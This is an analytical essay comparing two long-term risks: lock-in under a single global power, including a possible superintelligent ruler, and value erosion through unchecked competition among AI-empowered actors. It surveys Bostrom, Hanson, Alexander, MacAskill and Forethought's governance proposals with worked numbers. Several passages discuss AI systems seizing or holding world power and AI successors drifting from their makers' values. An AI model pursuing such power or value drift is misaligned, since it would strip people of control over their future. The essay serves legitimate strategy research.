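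The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" whether good values have inherent disadvantages of this kind. A commenter on a forum version of the talk guessed that leaving Locust-like settlers completely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter also thought serious precautions would be necessary if defence in space proved too weak, or while this was still uncertain. The answer seems to depend heavily on how strong defence is.

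### Cases that fit neither type

Values can become locked in without a single ruler, and having one may not stop them from eroding. The table gives the likely result in several mixed cases.

| Case | What happens to values |
|---|---|
| Secure territories with no common ruler | Probably locked in, perhaps differently in each, after some erosion in the race |
| Many agents with frozen values | Locked in, though competition may still erode their shares |
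| A few rich powers | Neither, while the balance lasts |
| Competition under chosen rules | Locked in as far as the rules are, with erosion if they reward the wrong thing |
| A singleton with rivalry inside it | Either or both |
| Alternation between rule and competition | Either, both or neither, depending on what each period destroys |

Values could be frozen without a single ruler. Suppose delegation were perfect, so that every person or firm could build AI successors that shared its values exactly, and those successors could do the same. The economy could change beyond recognition while its mix of values stayed the same, provided that no group grew faster than the others or took what they held. Assadi counts any path that the leading actors might have bargained for as a chosen future, so a stable division among such agents could be a way of choosing the future that his flowchart leaves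 out.

People might still regret the result. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't begin with older views firmly built in. If everyone designed their successors to agree with them, that source of change would disappear even without a dictator.

Perfect delegation would also have to slow growth very little. Suppose a careful group checks each successor and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a reckless group skips the checks and grows by 12 per cent. Each year 3 per cent of the reckless group's members acquire new values. Its original values therefore spread by only about 8.6 per cent a year, more slowly than the careful group's, but the reckless group as a whole still outgrows the careful one. Competition would then favour groups that don't care whether their successors share their values. The advantage would disappear if checking barely slowed growth,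 or if growth ended and there was little left to gain by skipping the checks.

Concentrating ownership among a few owners can remove some traps without an agreement between them. On Alexander's lake, anyone who owned more than 300 of the thousand farms would run filters voluntarily, so the water would stay clean with three equal owners but not with four.

This works for harms that fall partly on whoever causes them, but it doesn't stop a race for relative position, which can trap two rivals as badly as two hundred. An agreement is easier to monitor among fewer powers, since three powers form only three pairs of rivals, while a hundred form 4,950. A few rich powers could also give up some efficiency for a while, but if one of them spent less on things other than growth and steadily outgrew the rest, the others would have less room to do so. While the arrangement lasts, it neither locks values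 in nor erodes them, but nothing guarantees that it will last. The powers might also use their position to exploit everyone else.

**Competition under chosen rules.** A football league can cap what its clubs spend on players. The clubs still compete fiercely, but they can't bankrupt one another by bidding up wages. The cap holds only as long as the best clubs can't do better by leaving to form their own league. Between states, such rules would need a world government, a reliable treaty or some other barrier to leaving. The rules could preserve a few values and let everything else vary, if whoever enforced them could resist competitors who wanted to rewrite them. But if the rules measured success badly, people would gain by sacrificing whatever the measure left out, and good enforcement would make the damage harder to escape.

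**Rivalry inside a singleton.** Bostrom says that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment because it could step in later if something went wrong. To last, it would also have to stop internal developments from overturning its constitution. It might manage this and still lose its founders' values through competition among its own departments. Departments that put their own growth ahead of their purpose could slowly take over the budget without any rebellion, just as a faster-growing type takes over a population. An authority that watched for this and corrected budgets could prevent it, but only if the officials making the corrections were immune to the same pressure.

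**Alternation.** A world government could break up into competing states, and one of those states might later unite the world again. MacAskill points out that civilisation could become locked in to a changing pattern, such as a cycle of boom and bust, even if no regime is permanent. How this affects values depends on whether losses can be reversed. If competition gives one way of life a growth disadvantage of one percentage point a year for a thousand years, its numbers relative to its rivals fall by a factor of about 22,000. A later government that reversed the disadvantage for another thousand years would undo the fall, as long as some people still lived that way. If each period instead carried a 5 per cent chance of wiping out that way of life for good, its chance of surviving twenty periods would be 36 per cent.

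## Weighing one danger against the other

An authority that could inspect every laboratory and overrule every army might end arms races for good, but it could also stop a revolt, and whoever captured it would face no rivals. Dividing power makes a coup harder, but it usually also makes it harder for the parties to agree to end an arms race.

Suppose an army buys all its AI from one company, and plotters have a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of that company. If the army instead uses three suppliers, each with the same independent risk, and the plotters need all three, their chance falls to 0.1 per cent. But the chance that somebody dangerous controls at least one supplier rises to 27 per cent. Whether the army is safer depends on how much damage one rogue supplier could do.

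### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If the easier bomb were possible, secrecy would eventually fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and no government could remove all the world's glass and metal.

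The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
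3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still prefer the risk of devastation to the risk of permanent tyranny, since people might recover from devastation.

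Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
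| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Everyone underestimates a risk | More caution |

Types 2a and 2b are multipolar traps, much like Fearon's gunslingers and Alexander's fish farms. Type 1 requires no competition, so it could threaten even a world whose states had no conflicts.

It also demands extraordinarily good policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still fail to save 80 cities. If one attack could kill everybody, keeping the total risk near 1 per cent would require police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

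Persuasion would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. Cutting the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures, which has a probability of log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 per cent.

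So he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a drone or the police. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A pandemic that killed billions could still start in a single state that refused to take part, so someone would need the power to compel every state. Under the hypothesis, this could be an international institution or one dominant superpower.

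### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom admits that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Stronger policing at home could also make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' skill at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

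One compromise would be to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Waiting to build it until someone makes a dangerous discovery might be too late, because the warning could be as short as a few hours or days. But he calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and says it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests designing it to work only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny if it took the place of a reckless one begun in a panic.

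He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He does not say whether the case for surveillance and global governance outweighs the case against them.

### Criticisms of the hypothesis

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's case does rest mostly on thought experiments. He acknowledges that no human civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, though he attributes this to luck.

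Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating technological discovery as random draws from an urn. Researchers could instead map which technologies depend on which others, then look for dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. This would make it easier to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom also recommends. Publishing the map might be risky, however, because would-be destroyers could use it to find the same branches.

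Ćirković also points out that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance state meant to catch such people could also create some of them.

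A novel cannot show how large the effect is, but we can work out how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks, it would do more harm than good only if it made would-be attackers more than a hundred times as numerous. If it stopped half of them, doubling the number of would-be attackers would cancel the benefit. So the effect is a stronger objection to oppressive surveillance that misses many attacks than to the nearly perfect kind Bostrom describes.

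In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry more about who would be in charge. They see the Panopticon as the result of uncritically accepting the logic of security. Threats are usually direct and looming, but risks can be distant and uncertain, so emergency measures against them may never have to end. They also warn that a powerful group could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call the general problem "response risk", the danger that remedies for existential risk will do more harm than good.

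These political objections are reasons to expect less from any authority that people set up to guard against a black ball, but they do not show that the urn contains none.

### Rival verdicts

Alexander thinks only a power above all competition, which he calls a Gardener, could end the traps for good. A human king would not be enough, because his kingdom would still have to compete with its neighbours, so Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values. He expects some superintelligence to gain that much power anyway, so for him the question is which one. If several AI systems were likely to hold one another in check, his case for deliberately creating a ruler would be much weaker.

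Hanson has answered him directly. Competition has shaped life for four billion years and brains for at least half a billion, and Hanson believes the lives it produced have, on average, been worth living. He thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for decay and self-destruction in large systems. A world government, in his view, might suffer from both problems, and might also block space settlement because distant settlers would be hard to control. He would risk creating a single AI ruler only if every other path led to almost nothing of value.

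Hanson also accepts that his descendants' values will change. If people came to communicate mostly by text, for example, they might lose interest in music and express themselves artistically in writing. He doesn't find that terrible. He expects people eventually to value reproduction directly, after which their values would not need to change again.

Both parts of this are open to dispute. Most wild animals die young, so it is far from obvious that the average life has been good. And Bostrom worries that consciousness itself might disappear, which would be much worse than losing an interest in music.

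Hanson proposes trying promising solutions on a small scale and letting the successful ones spread. This could work for the fish farms, since one lake could try Artir's contract and other lakes could copy it. It would not work if one farmer tried a filter alone, because he would lose $299 a month. Nor can anyone test a world government on a small scale, because a smaller government would have neighbours, and having none is what makes a world government different.

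The philosopher Nick Land welcomes what Alexander fears. He argues that a very intelligent machine could not have just any goal, and that a machine devoted to increasing its own intelligence would outcompete machines with other aims. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, shares some of his enthusiasm. Its founders think the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. They feel no special loyalty to biological life and oppose central control of AI. Even if Land is right about which machines would win, it doesn't follow that anyone should want them to, any more than people should want Bostrom's plague to win.

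MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, favors avoiding both irreversible outcomes for as long as possible. His aim is "viatopia", a society on track to reach a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. People could agree on this aim without agreeing on what such an outcome looks like.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, hopes that the gains from new technology will be large enough to make rivals share them. To illustrate, suppose two powers have one unit of resources each, and each power's welfare is the logarithm of its resources. They can share the gains equally or fight, in which case the winner takes all the gains and the loser keeps only its original unit. If technology raises the total to 4 units, a power prefers to fight when its chance of winning is above about 63 per cent. If the total rises to 1,000, that threshold is about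 90 per cent. For a power that valued every unit equally, the threshold would be 50 per cent in both cases.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software. This is appealing because strong defences could protect people from attackers without giving them a ruler, which would address both dangers at once. But the same defences would protect a dictator as well as a free city. The approach would also fail against weapons that always stay ahead of defences, a limit Bostrom also sees in his own proposal to develop protective technologies first.

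### Four measures

The two dangers differ in how likely they are, how bad they would typically be, how much their outcomes vary and how easily people could reverse them.

| Measure | Lasting singleton | Unchecked competition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Caplan gives 5 per cent to one bad kind, a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | No reliable figure; Assadi offers only a lower bound that depends on other estimates |
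| Typical case | Depends on who rules and how | Perhaps crowded and hard-working, and possibly without conscious life |
| Spread of outcomes | Very wide | Narrower if similar pressures act everywhere |
| Reversibility | Very low once the ruler is secure | Fairly high at first, but low once nobody wants back what they have lost |

The probabilities are hard to compare, because Caplan's estimate covers only some singletons and competition doesn't necessarily end badly. How good a typical outcome of competition would be depends a lot on whether the winners would be conscious and enjoy their lives.

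If a hundred independent societies each had a 50 per cent chance of being good, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that between 40 and 60 were good. A single world society with the same odds would be all good or all bad. But having many societies protects only against independent mistakes. If competition pushed all hundred to give up the same thing, having a hundred of them would make no difference.

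A competitive world can still form a singleton later, whereas a secure singleton can prevent any return to competition. Assadi quotes Caplan, who observes that a world tyranny, with no rivals to keep up with, could follow the simple rule "Avoid all change". Competition can do irreversible damage too, for instance by using up distant galaxies or eliminating everyone who cares about art.

### When the ranking flips

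The choice between the two depends heavily on the chance that a singleton would be good. The table below uses invented values: 100 for a good singleton, 30 for unchecked competition, 0 for a bad singleton that merely wastes the future, and −50 for a bad singleton that fills the future with suffering.

| Chance that the singleton is good | Expected value if a bad one is wasteful | Expected value if a bad one is cruel | Competition |
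|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | −20 | 30 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 80 | 70 | 30 |

If *G* is the value of a good singleton, *B* the value of a bad one and *M* the value of competition, the singleton is the better bet when the chance that it is good exceeds

(*M* − *B*) ÷ (*G* − *B*)

That threshold is 30 per cent in the wasteful case and about 53 per cent in the cruel one.

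The formula may also explain why Alexander and Hanson disagree. Suppose both gave a singleton a 40 per cent chance of being good and thought a bad one would be cruel. If Alexander valued competition at 5, his threshold would be about 37 per cent and he would choose the singleton. If Hanson valued it at 80, his threshold would be about 87 per cent and he would reject it. They could agree about the dangers of AI rulers and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about where competition leads.

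Waiting may be better than either choice. With a 40 per cent chance of a good singleton and a cruel bad one, creating it immediately is worth 10 and competition is worth 30. Suppose people could first find out which kind of singleton they would get, and create only a good one. The expected value would then be

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58

Even if their test gave the wrong answer one time in five, waiting would be worth about 43. This is the best argument for keeping options open, but it assumes that the delay is safe and that people will act on what they learn. If they had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything while they waited, the plan would be worth only 29, even with a perfect test.

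### Temporary commitments

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* collects MacAskill's proposals for avoiding irreversible choices. He says nobody has examined them in depth, and he expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

One option is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years, so that past generations could not bind living ones. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Because AI could make twenty years feel like centuries, Forethought suggests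 that a law might expire after a certain amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

MacAskill imagines a global convention that has one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. If it needed longer, it could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. A commenter objects that this could itself gradually lead to lock-in. If each period were twelve times as long as the one before, the month and the year would be followed by terms of 12 and then 144 years.

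Expiry dates create other problems. If an arms treaty were due to end in twenty years, each side would have reason to start preparing before then, and might fear that the other had started earlier. A temporary government could also use its term to make sure nobody could refuse it another. Expiry dates are therefore safest for questions such as the rights of AI systems, where people don't know enough to decide well but letting a decision lapse would not leave anyone defenceless.

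### Early space claims

A second proposal is to restrict claims to resources in space. This could prevent one country from turning a brief technological lead into permanent dominance, and could also delay a wasteful race. The rules might be bans, requirements for international approval or norms, and they could be designed to take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

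Forethought thinks it might be easy to add a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few governments take such travel seriously, so few would object. But for the same reason, they might not feel bound by the clause once they could reach the resources there. A government would also gain the most from breaking it while everyone else was still obeying. The United States already takes a very permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space.

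### Preventing a seizure of power

Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers, let more than one branch of government oversee it, and limit even the most senior executives' access. Forethought proposes giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them defend democracy, and giving people under autocracies communication tools that are hard to censor.

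Some of these measures conflict with the remedies for a vulnerable world. A tool that hid dissidents from an autocrat might also hide someone building a weapon. Other measures could strengthen competition. Forethought suggests that democracies might speed up their own AI development to stop autocracies from dominating the world, but acknowledges that such actions could feed an arms race. Rules against coups seem less likely to intensify competition, since a country can stop its leaders from using its army against it without falling behind its rivals.

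### A slower AI transition

Slowing AI development during an intelligence explosion would give people more time to deal with almost every other problem. The obvious obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma, because if the United States slowed down, China might speed up and overtake it. Forethought is somewhat hopeful, since political leaders have little to gain from an upheaval that might remove them. Each country would also probably learn through spying if the other sped up, so they could respond to each other's choices over many rounds.

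One approach is to let a leading country or coalition get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. It could then keep humans involved in important decisions and avoid merging its companies' computers, a step that might triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But a lead that long may also let it dominate the world. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a single country where several companies share power. Another approach is to limit new power stations or chip production, which would not require a leader and would be easier to check than limits on software.

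MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is much more feasible than one lasting decades, and that leaders could keep extending it as they learned more. If the chance of an extension were 80 per cent each month, the pause would last five months on average, with about a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than ten months. A commenter warns that people who want faster progress might oppose even the first month because they would see it as the start of an indefinite ban.

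### Can anyone stop value erosion?

Even if value erosion is the more likely danger, it may not be the best one to work on. Assadi defines the tractability of the problem as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to stop it)

He suspects that this difference is small. If competition is powerful enough to determine the future, people should doubt that they can change the outcome by deciding well. For example, reducing the chance of value erosion from 30 to 29 per cent would achieve less than reducing the chance of an equally bad tyranny from 10 to 7 per cent.

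This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary restraint, because competitors who hold back lose ground to those who don't. It is weaker against measures that competitors would adopt for their own benefit, such as better defences or a treaty that each side can verify. An effort might also work if it came early, before competition had removed the people willing to make it.

Assadi also warns that efforts to stop value erosion could make other dangers worse, since moving towards a world government raises the risk of global tyranny. If such an effort reduced the chance of value erosion by 5 percentage points but raised the chance of tyranny by 2, it would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than two and a half times as bad as value erosion. He therefore suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.
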